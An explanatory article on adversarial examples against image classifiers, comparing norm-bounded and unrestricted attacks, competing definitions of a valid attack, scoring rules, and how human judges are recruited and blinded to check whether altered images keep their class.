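# Checking with human judges whether unrestricted adversarial images keep their class

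## Why does an unrestricted attack need people to check its label?

An unrestricted adversarial example is an image that people classify correctly but a computer model classifies wrongly, and it need not closely resemble an existing picture. The attacker may recolour a photograph, give an object a new texture or have a generative model draw a new picture. Changes that large may alter what the picture shows, in which case the model's "wrong" answer may be right, so researchers ask people what they see.

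An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for every label. Developers train it on labeled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to lower a loss, which measures how badly its outputs match the known labels. Much of the research uses MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err, and the classifier under attack is called the victim model.

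### Attacks inside a small budget

In the best-known adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet pictures. The network classified the panda as a gibbon, though a person would not notice the change. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprints the result. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, which on the network's scale corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

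Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes one line:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $J$ the loss. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each number in the image raises the loss, and the method moves every number by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs. If the weights have average size $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and $\epsilon$ at 0.007, the score moves by 7, although no input moves by more than 0.007.

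A norm-bounded attack may change an image only within a fixed numerical distance. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, that distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and a typical limit is 8/255 of the full range. Other norms add up the changes or count how many pixels differ.

The distance limit is the part of a threat model that sets what the attacker may do. A threat model also states what the attacker wants and knows. The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. A "white-box" attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a "black-box" attacker can at most send it images and read the answers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, asked anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model.

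That limit serves two purposes. The first is to restrict the attacker, who could otherwise paint a gibbon over the panda, and no classifier could be expected to still answer "panda". A fixed budget rules this out and makes a claim of robustness precise enough to refute. The second purpose is to supply the new image's label. The usual definition assumes, as Carlini and colleagues state, that small changes do not alter the true class of the input. If the original is a panda and every value has stayed within the budget, the researcher can therefore label the new image "panda" without anyone looking at it.

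Adversarial training, the standard defence, depends on this. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly on the attack images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

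The inner part searches the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that worst loss, averaged over the training pictures. The loss is computed on the altered picture $x+\delta$, but the label $y$ belongs to the original $x$, and no one has labelled $x+\delta$.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already compared adversarial training to a procedure in which the model requests labels for new points, except that a rule which "copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human labeller. Their final MNIST runs used all 60,000 training images and continually recomputed the attacks against the current model, so no team of people could have labelled the results as they appeared. The training cut the error rate on fast-gradient attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues, who repeated the gradient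 step many times and brought the image back within the perturbation limit after each one, reached more than 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

The largest budget at which the copied label still holds depends on the images. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed pixel changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be easy to see in a photograph. They justified this because the digits are almost pure ink or no ink, and people could still read the altered ones without difficulty. So this budget also relied on human judgment, made once for the whole dataset.

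### What changes without the budget

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave the two kinds of attack formal definitions. Both rely on an oracle $o$, a function that returns the true label of an image and stands for what people would answer. The oracle covers only a set $\mathcal{O}$ of images that look realistic to people, so a field of static has no true label at all. The classifier is $f$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of labelled test images. The first definition describes the norm-bounded case:

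$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T},\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \wedge\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

In words, $x$ lies close to a test image $x'$ that the classifier gets right, both images have the same true label, and the classifier gets $x$ wrong. The definition of an unrestricted adversarial example keeps only the end of that chain:

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

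Every image in $\mathcal{A}_p$ is in $\mathcal{O}$ and satisfies $o(x) \ne f(x)$, which is all that $\mathcal{A}_u$ requires, so $\mathcal{A}_p$ is a subset of $\mathcal{A}_u$, but not the reverse. Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign that an attacker makes from scratch, in a different font and a smaller size. It need not be close to any picture in a test set, but drivers would still read it as a stop sign. $\mathcal{A}_u$ also includes unmodified photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

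Both definitions use the true label $o(x)$, and the norm-bounded one explicitly requires $o(x) = o(x')$. Song and colleagues point out that earlier researchers assumed this equality held because $x$ was close to a labelled image $x'$. An unrestricted attack has no such $x'$ to take the label from. The oracle is defined as what people would say, so the direct way to find $o(x)$ is to ask them.

A calculation by Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, which proposed a contest on pictures of birds and bicycles, gives an idea of how little room the budget covers. They considered images of 229 by 229 pixels with 256 possible values per pixel, which makes $256^{229^2}$ images in all. A budget of 16 levels up or down leaves about 32 values for each pixel, so at most $32^{229^2}$ images surround each test picture. With 40,152 test pictures, and ignoring overlaps,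 the share of all images that falls inside some budget is at most

$$40152 \times \left(\frac{32}{256}\right)^{229^2} \approx 10^{-47354}$$

Brown and colleagues printed $1/10^{4494}$, which does not follow from their own inputs. Each of the 52,441 pixels contributes a factor of one eighth, whose base-10 logarithm is about −0.903, so together they contribute about −47,359. The 40,152 test pictures add back less than 5, which gives about $10^{-47354}$. The inputs are also rough. A range of 16 up or down contains 33 values, counting "no change", which gives about $10^{-46654}$, and a colour image has three values per pixel, which makes the share far smaller again. These corrections don't affect their conclusion that the budget covers a vanishing part of image space.

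However, the number does not measure the share of recognisable pictures that the budget leaves out, because nearly all of those images are static that nobody could name. A more telling example is a second photograph of the same bird, taken one step to the left, which will normally differ from the first by more than 16 levels at many pixels. A norm-bounded test would never include the second photograph, even though it plainly shows the same bird.

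### How unrestricted attacks alter an image

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for human studies of these attacks, sort them by what they change.

- **Colour attacks** leave the shapes alone and alter the hues, either by shifting hue and saturation while holding brightness fixed or by recolouring regions, such as a wall, that people accept in many colours.
- **Texture attacks** adjust a picture until the statistics of its surface patterns resemble those of another image, often one from the class that the attacker wants the model to report.
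- **Generator-based attacks** start from a class label and a string of random numbers, and search for numbers from which a trained generator draws a picture that the victim gets wrong.
- **Diffusion-based attacks** use a model that makes pictures by removing noise in steps, and push its intermediate results towards an image that the victim gets wrong.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes a recent variant in which a language model writes instructions for changing the background, weather, material or colour, and an image editor carries them out.

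Most of these methods include a step meant to preserve the image's class. The colour attack in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) uses a colouring network that gives a range of plausible colours for each pixel. Where the range is narrow, as on a road, which is nearly always grey, the attack supplies the original colour as a hint. It makes its large changes where the range is wide, as on an umbrella. Without such hints, the attack produces implausible colours. In one run it turned the road blue, and the victim model classified the image as a tench, a fish that usually appears against blue water in the training pictures. The car on the road was still plainly visible, so the image kept its class despite the clumsy change. In the method of Song, Go and Jung, a language model checks that the main subject is still there. They also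 found that between 0.9% and 6.5% of the proposed edits named another ImageNet class. They didn't count an attack as successful when the victim model predicted that class, since the editor might have added the named object to the image.

These devices are programs, and they can fail in the cases that the attack is searching for. Suppose a generator is meant to draw sevens, but people read 2% of its images as ones. The victim also labels all of those as ones, and it mislabels 1% of the genuine sevens. In 10,000 draws, there are 200 accidental ones and 98 genuine sevens that the victim mislabels. An attacker who keeps every image that the victim does not label a seven collects 298 images, and the victim was right about roughly two thirds of them. Most of the collected attacks are therefore invalid even though the generator is 98% reliable, because the search keeps the generator's mistakes along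 with the victim's.

Song and colleagues tried to reduce the risk that an image no longer shows its intended class by adding a term to the search that rewards images a second classifier still assigns to that class. This helps only to the extent that the second classifier's errors are unrelated to those of the attacked classifier, as they hypothesized. They still paid workers to label the images.

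Diffusion attacks can push an image directly towards another class. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) take a photograph, run the last five steps of a diffusion model backwards to get a partly noisy version, and then remove the noise. During this process, they query the target model for its probabilities up to 720 times per image and use them to adjust the image's compressed representation. They limit each change to that representation but set no limit on the final pixels. Average accuracy on four adversarially trained models fell from 83.2% on clean images to 9.6%, so training against small perturbations gave little protection.

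A stronger version of the attack finds the victim model's second-choice class at each step and steers the image towards it. This cut average accuracy across eleven other victims from 12.1% to 6.1%, but Chen and colleagues warn that strong steering can add features of the competing class. Accuracy here means agreement with the original label. If the second choice for a photograph of a lizard is "chameleon" and the steering turns the animal into one, a victim that correctly answers "chameleon" is marked wrong. The steering also worsened the Fréchet Inception Distance, their measure of image quality, from 59.6 to 67.4, but this measure compares the statistics of whole collections of images and does not show whether a particular lizard is still a lizard. Only looking at the images could settle how much of the extra drop in accuracy came from images that changed class and how much from real mistakes.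 The rules of Brown and colleagues' contest require human judges to look at every submitted image to obtain its true class, because the attacks need not stay near any labelled image.

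## What makes an unrestricted attack valid?

Researchers who ask people what an attack image shows also have to decide what else makes the attack count: how firmly the judges must agree, whether the image may look tampered with, and whether it must derive from an existing photograph. They have made these choices differently, largely because they want different things from an attack.

### Any image that people get right

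Song and colleagues set the loosest condition, which is that people can label the image and the model gives it a different label. They reason that any input that fools a classifier without confusing people is a potential security threat.

In their experiments, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each digit from 0 to 9, all of which the victim model did not recognise as that digit. They counted successes more narrowly here, including an image only if most of the workers who labelled it named the intended digit. Against the stronger of two classifiers with proven resistance to small pixel changes, 88.8% of the images passed. Every image had already fooled the model, so this figure, which they called a success rate, is a validity rate, the share of model-fooling images that kept their label according to people.

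Some of the remaining 11.2% may also fit their definition. Suppose the generator was meant to draw a 7, but the workers see a 1 and the model classifies the image as a 4. The attack counts as a failure even though the model misclassified the image.

### An image beyond dispute

Brown and colleagues designed their bird-or-bicycle contest around the goal of a model that makes "no confident mistakes". Such a model may decline to answer when it is unsure, and it fails only when it confidently misclassifies a clear picture. The organisers therefore wanted pictures whose class no sensible person would dispute, and they reject an image if even one judge is uncertain.

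A valid image must show a recognisable bird or bicycle that fills at least half of it, with no part cut off or hidden. The object must also be real, so toys, drawings and sculptures don't count, although a photorealistic rendering is acceptable.

These conditions make it hard for a defender to blame the picture for the model's mistake. They also exclude errors that would matter in practice. For example, a driver would recognise a bicycle half hidden behind a parked van, but the contest would not accept a photograph of it.

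### An image that also looks unmodified

Fazlija and colleagues add a requirement about appearance. They complain that the literature describes unrestricted adversarial examples only loosely, and they give a formal definition in the 2026 version of their SCOOTER paper. The definition starts with an image $x$ that has exactly one correct label $c$, which the victim model $f$ predicts correctly. The attacker changes $x$, with no fixed limit on pixel distance, to produce $x'$. This new image is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions.

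The first is that people's most common label stays the same. If $h(x)$ is the label that human annotators most often give to image $x$, this means

$$h(x') = h(x)$$

The condition does not require much agreement. If 90 of 100 people call the original a dog, and the altered version gets 40 votes for "dog", 35 for "wolf" and 25 for "fox", it passes even though most people no longer call it a dog.

The second condition is that the model disagrees with people about the altered image:

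$$f(x') \neq h(x')$$

The third concerns realism ratings, which are people's judgments of whether an image looks unmodified. Fazlija and colleagues use a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). If $R_H$ is the rating and $\Delta$ a tolerance, the average ratings of altered and original images must satisfy

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\big| \le \Delta$$

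They set $\Delta$ at 0.2. If the original photographs average 0.9, the altered ones must average between 0.7 and 1.1. They test this over all of an attack's images together, so one glaring recolouring can pass if the attack's other images look convincing. (All six attacks in their study failed.)

An attack image is compared with the collection that the originals came from, not with an ideal photograph. Many ImageNet pictures are old, with low resolution and uneven lighting, so an attack image with the same flaws still fits in. Researchers can also apply the definition to cartoons or virtual-reality scenes, where nothing looks like a photograph.

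Assuming that each image has one correct label rules out attacks that only move the model from one defensible label to another, such as from "desk" to "lamp" for a photograph of a desk with a lamp on it. Requiring the model to classify the original correctly prevents an attacker from submitting an unchanged image that the model already got wrong.

The conditions still do not require people's most common label for the original to be the correct one. For example, a model might correctly identify a photograph of a rare dog breed that most people mistake for a more common breed. An almost untouched copy would meet all three conditions, although the model is right and the people are wrong. Fazlija and colleagues clearly intend the two labels to match, but a researcher has to check that they do. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) avoids the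 problem by taking the true label from experts or accurate physical measurements rather than from the average person.

The definition also excludes images generated from scratch, as in the work of Song and colleagues, because these images have no original to compare with. Fazlija and colleagues present this exclusion as a simplification. Extending the definition would not be hard. The class given to the generator could replace the original label, and raters could compare the generated images with a collection of real photographs.

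### What a real attacker needs

A picture that would alarm a security guard may work perfectly well on a system that nobody watches. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, therefore argue that the rules should come from what a plausible attacker wants and is able to do. They distinguish five degrees of freedom:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that people cannot detect.
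- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker receives an image and may change it visibly, as long as it clearly shows the same thing. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop it or film it off a television screen to get past copyright software, and the viewers will put up with that.
- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may supply anything that seems genuine to a person. A banned visitor facing both a camera and a guard can wear any disguise that looks like a real face.
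- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may supply anything that carries a certain message or function. A spammer can design an image in any way that still delivers the advertisement.
- *Unconstrained input.* The attacker may supply anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make a change indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps because it makes an attack easier to deny and slower to detect, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change can usually make an obvious one. They reviewed the standard examples in the literature. For example, someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

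They also tried a content-preserving attack on the MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it with small changes. They altered only background pixels more than two pixels from the digit's strokes, and made no attempt to hide the changes. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack they drew random lines across the images, and it typically took six tries to produce an error. The digits remained legible in both attacks.

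The background rule worked because MNIST digits are bright strokes on a dark field. For images in general, Gilmer and colleagues see no obvious function for deciding whether a change has preserved the content, so their approach also needs people to look at the images.

In what Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures and hopes the model gets one wrong. Any model with a nonzero error rate is vulnerable. Song and colleagues' definition also includes such pictures, but Fazlija and colleagues' SCOOTER definition excludes them because it requires the model to classify the original correctly. The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. A company defending a product has to worry about every error an attacker could exploit, while a researcher comparing attack methods wants to know what each method adds to the errors already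 there.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the Gilmer paper, partly dissents in it. He doubts that the overall quantity of errors matters much for security. An attacker cares more about whether errors are easy to find, occur reliably and carry over to other models. The fast gradient sign method reaches only a tiny set of images, yet it finds an error for most undefended models almost every time.

### A blue banana, a generated stop sign and a blurred dog

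Suppose an attacker turns a banana blue and the model no longer recognises it, though everyone who sees the picture still answers "banana". The attack is probably valid under Song and colleagues' definition, but they define the true label only for images that look realistic to people, and a blue banana might not. Judges working by Brown and colleagues' rules could also accept it, unless one of them suspects it is a plastic toy. The SCOOTER definition would exclude an attack that mostly produced such pictures, because raters would notice the colour and the average rating would drop. For Gilmer and colleagues, the answer depends on the situation. The colour doesn't matter if the picture only has to get past an unattended filter, but it may matter if an inspector also looks at it.

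Song and colleagues had in mind cases such as a stop sign that a generator creates from scratch, and they count the image as valid if people read it as a stop sign. Brown and colleagues' rules, applied to road signs, would admit a photorealistic stop sign and reject a drawing. The SCOOTER definition does not apply because there is no source image. But an attacker can put up a newly made sign without a source image, and a car that misreads it is in as much danger as one that misreads an altered sign.

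The last case is a photograph of a dog, so blurred that half the judges call it a cat, and the model also classifies it as a cat. Brown and colleagues would exclude it as ambiguous. Song and colleagues take the majority vote of five workers, which here would be decided by chance. The first SCOOTER condition has the same weakness. If "dog" wins by a single vote, the model's prediction counts as an error although almost half the judges agree with it. The blur would probably lower the realism rating, but this is a poor safeguard because it would not help if the source photographs were blurred as well.

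Brown and colleagues' rule handles the dog best, because it is unfair to count an answer as a model's mistake when half of all people would give it. But an attacker may be content with a picture that only some people can read, such as a blurred spam image whose advertisement half the recipients can make out.

### When people's label changes

To turn these judgments into a score, a researcher has to choose what to compare the model's answer with. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three choices in the literature: the model's answer to the original image, the true label of the original, and the true label of the altered image. All three give the same result if the model classified the original correctly and the change did not affect the true label.

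Comparing the model's answer on the altered image with its earlier answer, or with people's label for the altered image, can give different results when the alteration changes that label. Suppose people called the original image A and call the altered one B. The model was right about the original, so its earlier answer was also A, and comparing with that answer gives the same result as comparing with the original label.

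| Model's answer to the altered image | Scored by the original label (A) | Scored by the human label (B) |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | wrong |
| B | wrong | correct |
| C | wrong | wrong |

Suppose an attack changes an image of class A so that people now see class B, but the image keeps its original label. Under that label, a model that answers A counts as robust, although it missed the change, and one that correctly answers B counts as fooled. Only a model that answers some other class, C, is wrong under both the original label and the class people now see.

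Scoring by the original label instead of the human label can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose 100 images of class A are altered, and people still label 80 of them A but label the other 20 B. Two models each get 50 of the 80 right. On the other 20, the first model answers A twice, B 15 times and C three times, while the second answers A 15 times, B twice and C three times. The first model scores 52% and the second 65% by the original label, but these scores are swapped by the human label.

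Diochnos and colleagues favour comparing the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered image. They point out that a perfect classifier, which always gives the true label, then has no adversarial errors, as one would expect. Under either of the other rules, it could look fragile because its answer changes whenever the true label does.

In practice, this label is usually missing. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, a 2019 paper that sets out the same three rules, describes the preferred rule as typically impossible to measure for this reason and uses the original label instead. Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other rules can approximate the preferred one. The approximation is weakest for unrestricted attacks, but human judges can supply the missing labels for at least a sample of those images.

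An attack can change an image's true class even under a fixed pixel limit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits to look like other digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave 100 of these images to a classifier with a proven guarantee against changes of that size. Its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, but matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed only that the classifier would keep its answer, and for many of these images that answer was no longer right.

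A third option is to discard every image whose label has changed. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) counts a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, which could be a person, gives the same label before and after. It treats disagreement on the other images as ordinary classification error. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) likewise does not count a change as adversarial if it alters the true label. The first SCOOTER condition has the same effect.

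In the example above, both models would then score 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. This score is fair to the model that answers B, but it leaves out the mistakes of the model that keeps answering A. It also leaves out the answer C, which would be an error under Song and colleagues' definition. Discarding these images therefore makes sense for measuring how well an attack preserves labels while fooling a model. To learn how often the model is wrong, a researcher should keep the images that people can clearly label and score the model's answers against the human labels.

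### Should visible tampering disqualify an attack?

The case for disqualifying an image that looks suspicious is strongest where a person sees it and can act. A phishing page, which imitates a bank's or a shop's website to steal passwords, has to get past detection software and then deceive a visitor. If the altered logo makes the visitor suspicious, the attack fails even though it fooled the software. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) argue that the threat from such pages depends on whether the attacks fool users as well as they fool models. At a checkpoint with a guard, an odd pair of glasses that defeats the face-recognition camera may still get its wearer stopped. Gilmer and colleagues note that where users of a website can report prohibited pictures, even a weak classifier may be good enough to deploy.

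However, many systems exist so that nobody has to look at the images. Borji gives the example of software that checks millions of faces. Having a person inspect every picture would defeat its purpose, and an attacker can wait until no one is watching. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), an early survey of the field, similarly argues that even though people can spot large changes, there is little reason to require the attacker to avoid them if the machine can't. Sometimes the people who do look are on the attacker's side, like the viewers of the pirated boxing match.

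Borji also gives a reason that does not depend on an attacker. A vision system should cope with blur, shadow, rotation and partly hidden objects. People notice these changes but can usually still recognize the object. If we don't count errors on visibly changed images, the test misses mistakes that the model will also make when such changes occur naturally.

Gilmer and colleagues observe that whether people notice a change depends on how long they have and whether they are motivated to look for it. A rater asked to find tampering will catch things that a passing driver would miss, so a poor realism rating does not prove that an attack would arouse suspicion in practice.

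The behavior of real attackers gives some support to the permissive view. Video pirates and spammers have made large, obvious changes for years. There is less evidence of more technical attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, cites an earlier finding that there was no concrete evidence of real intruders using a model's gradients to escape detection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would carry out such attacks maliciously.

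*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 271 industrial practitioners, gives the research more support. It found that the threat models behind the six most studied kinds of attack all apply somewhere in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more access to the system than is common. This criticism concerns what attackers know, so it gives no reason to require that their images look untouched.

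On balance, visible tampering should not decide whether the model made a mistake. If people confidently recognise the blue banana and the model does not, the model is wrong. Whether the attack would succeed is a separate question, and a realism rating helps answer it only when someone in the threat model would see the picture and could intervene. A researcher testing an unattended upload filter should therefore count the blue banana, while one testing a checkpoint with a guard has good reason to exclude a face that is obviously a mask.

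## How are people asked to label attack images?

Most ways of deciding whether an attack is valid need a human label. To get one, researchers usually show each attack image to several people, ask which class it shows, and combine the answers by a vote. The validity rate depends on the attack and on choices such as which answers the judges can give and how many of them have to agree.

### Two studies of generated images

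Song and colleagues hired their judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each page showed ten images with buttons for all the possible labels. Workers clicked the label they thought correct, or "N/A" if an image did not look legitimate or did not belong to any class. Five workers labelled each image, and their majority vote became its human label. To test the procedure, the researchers also had workers label ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels.

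The researchers chose tasks that workers would find easy. They used MNIST, photographs of house numbers, and celebrity portraits, which the workers sorted into female and male. They avoided CIFAR-10 because they thought its classes would be more ambiguous. Their results therefore come from fairly favourable conditions.

The main experiment attacked two digit classifiers with certificates, which are proofs that a model's answer stays the same for every change in a stated set. Here the set was all changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The proofs meant that an attack within this limit could succeed on at most 35% of images for the first model and 5.8% for the second. For the unrestricted attack, workers gave the intended label to 86.6% of the 10,000 digits that fooled the first model, compared with 88.8% for the second.

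The workers' vote matched the intended digit far less often for 1s than for other digits. It matched for only 48.3% of the 1s made against the first model and 57.3% of those made against the second, compared with 96.8% and 96.3% of the 8s. The 1s made up a tenth of the images but nearly two fifths of the failures, and without them the two averages would rise to 90.8% and 92.3%. The overall rate therefore overstates the validity of the 1s by more than 30 percentage points. The 1s may fail more often because a 1 is a single stroke, so a small hook or extra line can turn it into a 7 or a 4.

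Song and colleagues also used the votes as a filter when they tested whether images made to fool one model would fool others, keeping only images that had passed the vote. The accuracy of the first certified model fell from 95.8% on ordinary digits to 77.1% on these images. Without the filter, some of that drop could have come from digits that no longer showed the intended class.

*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports a much higher validity rate. Its image generator has "style" settings, which control large features such as the camera's viewpoint or the furniture in a bedroom, and "noise" settings, which control fine details. The attack starts from a generated picture and adjusts one kind of setting until the classifier mislabels the picture, usually after two to ten steps.

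Workers labelled 4,800 of these images, 200 per class for each of the two attacks. The classes were ten types of scene plus cars and cats. Each page showed nine images, and three workers labelled each image. Their majority vote matched the original label for 99.2% of the images. The rate was 99.7% for the noise attack and 98.7% for the style attack, whose coarser changes made a few pictures unrecognisable.

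This does not show that the attack of Poursaeed and colleagues preserves labels better than the attack on digits, because a stray line can turn one digit into another, while few people would mistake a cat for a car however the picture was altered. Their attack also stops as soon as the classifier is wrong, which helps keep the changes small.

The labelling study by Poursaeed and colleagues included only the scenes, cars and cats, so the 99.2% figure does not apply to the portraits they altered to attack a classifier that sorts faces into male and female. The portraits were the images whose labels were most likely to change. The researchers noticed that some of the altered women looked more masculine and some of the men had lost their beards.

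### Which images should people label?

In both studies, people labelled images that had already fooled the model, rather than a random sample of everything the attack produced. An attack success rate counts only these images, so their labels are the ones that need checking. They are also more likely to be invalid than the images the model got right, as in the earlier example of the generated sevens.

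Suppose a share $v$ of the attack's output keeps its original label. Let $a$ be the probability that the model gets such an image wrong, and $b$ the probability that its answer differs from the original label when the image has changed class. Among the images that seem to have fooled the model, the share that kept their label is

$$V = \frac{va}{va + (1-v)b}$$

An accurate model will usually predict the new class, so $b$ is close to 1. The table shows what happens if 98% of the attack's output is valid and $b$ is exactly 1.

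| Share of valid images that the model gets wrong | Validity rate among images that fooled it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97.8% |
| 50% | 96.1% |
| 10% | 83.1% |
| 1% | 32.9% |

A random sample would give 98% in every row, which is nearly right for a weak model but badly wrong for a very robust one. The last row uses the numbers from the example of the sevens. So a validity rate measured on one victim model may not hold for a more robust one, even if the attack's overall output is just as good.

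Song and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect most of their images to be valid. A generator turns a short list of numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. In a simple linear model with random weights, the worst small change to the input affects each output less, on average, when there are few inputs and many outputs. The generator should therefore be more stable than the classifier, so when the two disagree about an image's class, the classifier is more likely to be wrong.

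They acknowledged that this argument rests on strong assumptions. It fits their overall results, but not the 1s made to attack the first certified model. For slightly more than half of those images, the workers' vote differed from the generator's class, which only human labels could have revealed.

### Judges and control images

Almost anyone can judge digits or tell cats from cars, so researchers mostly hire online workers and try to screen out careless ones. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), a study of altered texts, accepted only workers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate above 98%. This kind of screening removes workers with a poor record, but not those who are tired or in a hurry on the day.

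Attention checks help identify people who click without looking. They are questions with an obvious answer, which such people often get wrong. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about altered film and business reviews. They recruited 200 of them through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and accepted only submissions that passed two attention checks.

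Even careful people mislabel some unaltered examples, and a study can measure how often by including them. Dyrmishi and colleagues gave each participant five altered and five original reviews in random order and asked whether each was positive or negative. No one saw both versions of the same review in this part of the study. Participants mislabelled 28.1% of the altered reviews and 11.2% of the originals, so the alterations can account for only about 17 percentage points of the errors on altered reviews.

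The ordinary digits in the study by Song and colleagues had the same purpose. The vote was wrong on only 0.4% of them, so inattention probably explains little of the 11% to 13% of attack images that failed. However, workers labelled these digits in a separate test. Mixing them in with the attack images, as with the reviews, is safer because the same people then label both in one session, and a tired or careless worker affects both rates.

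### Blinding and equivalence

A judge who knows an image's original label may see that class in a picture that would otherwise be unrecognisable. Blinding prevents this by hiding from the judges which images have been altered and what answer the researchers expect.

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) altered the pictures in multiple-choice homework questions so that AI assistants would choose a particular wrong answer, and wanted to check that the changes would not mislead students. The changes were norm-bounded, so we can learn little about unrestricted attacks from the results, but the careful study design would work equally well for those attacks.

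Five researchers with teaching experience estimated what share of students would choose each answer. For every question, each researcher saw only the clean picture or only the altered one. The choice was random but balanced so that both versions of every question were assessed. The researchers did not know which version they had, which wrong answer the attack targeted, or what the others had estimated.

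Braun and colleagues then tested whether the two versions were equivalent. They decided in advance that a difference of up to five percentage points in the estimated share of students choosing the attack's wrong answer would be acceptable. On average, the estimate was 2.75 points higher for the altered pictures, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.58 to 3.92 points. The interval excludes zero, so the alteration did seem to have a small effect. But it lies entirely within five points of zero, so the versions passed the test. (A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, which makes this the same as two tests at the usual 5% level, one for each limit.)

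For an unrestricted attack, the natural quantity to compare is the share of judges who give the original label to the clean and altered versions. An equivalence test is better than treating a non-significant difference as proof that nothing changed. Suppose a small study finds that judges recognise 3 percentage points fewer of the attack images than of the clean ones, with an interval from −8 to 14 points. The difference is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a loss of 14 points. An equivalence test with a five-point margin would fail, and the researcher would have to collect more labels.

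Braun and colleagues also ran a simpler check in which three annotators saw the clean and altered pictures side by side. For each of 300 pairs, they judged whether both pictures contained the same information for answering the question. They answered "same" in 92.8% of cases, "unsure" in 5.2% and "different" in 2.1%. Excluding the unsure answers, the share of "same" was 97.8%.

Comparing the original and altered pictures side by side is good for finding small changes in content, but it is a poor way to obtain a human label. Someone who sees a clear dog next to a blurred shape can easily tell that the shape is the same dog, even if they would not have recognised it alone. The model had to classify the altered picture without the original, so the judges should too. Unsure answers should also stay in the total, because a picture that people can't identify with any confidence has not clearly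 kept its class.

### How the answer options change the result

People who choose a label from a list can pick the expected answer without recognising the picture. Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed how large this effect can be in experiments on a slightly different question. They used "fooling images", which look like static or abstract patterns to people but which a classifier confidently assigns to a familiar class. They asked people to guess the classifier's label, and reported that about nine in ten participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.

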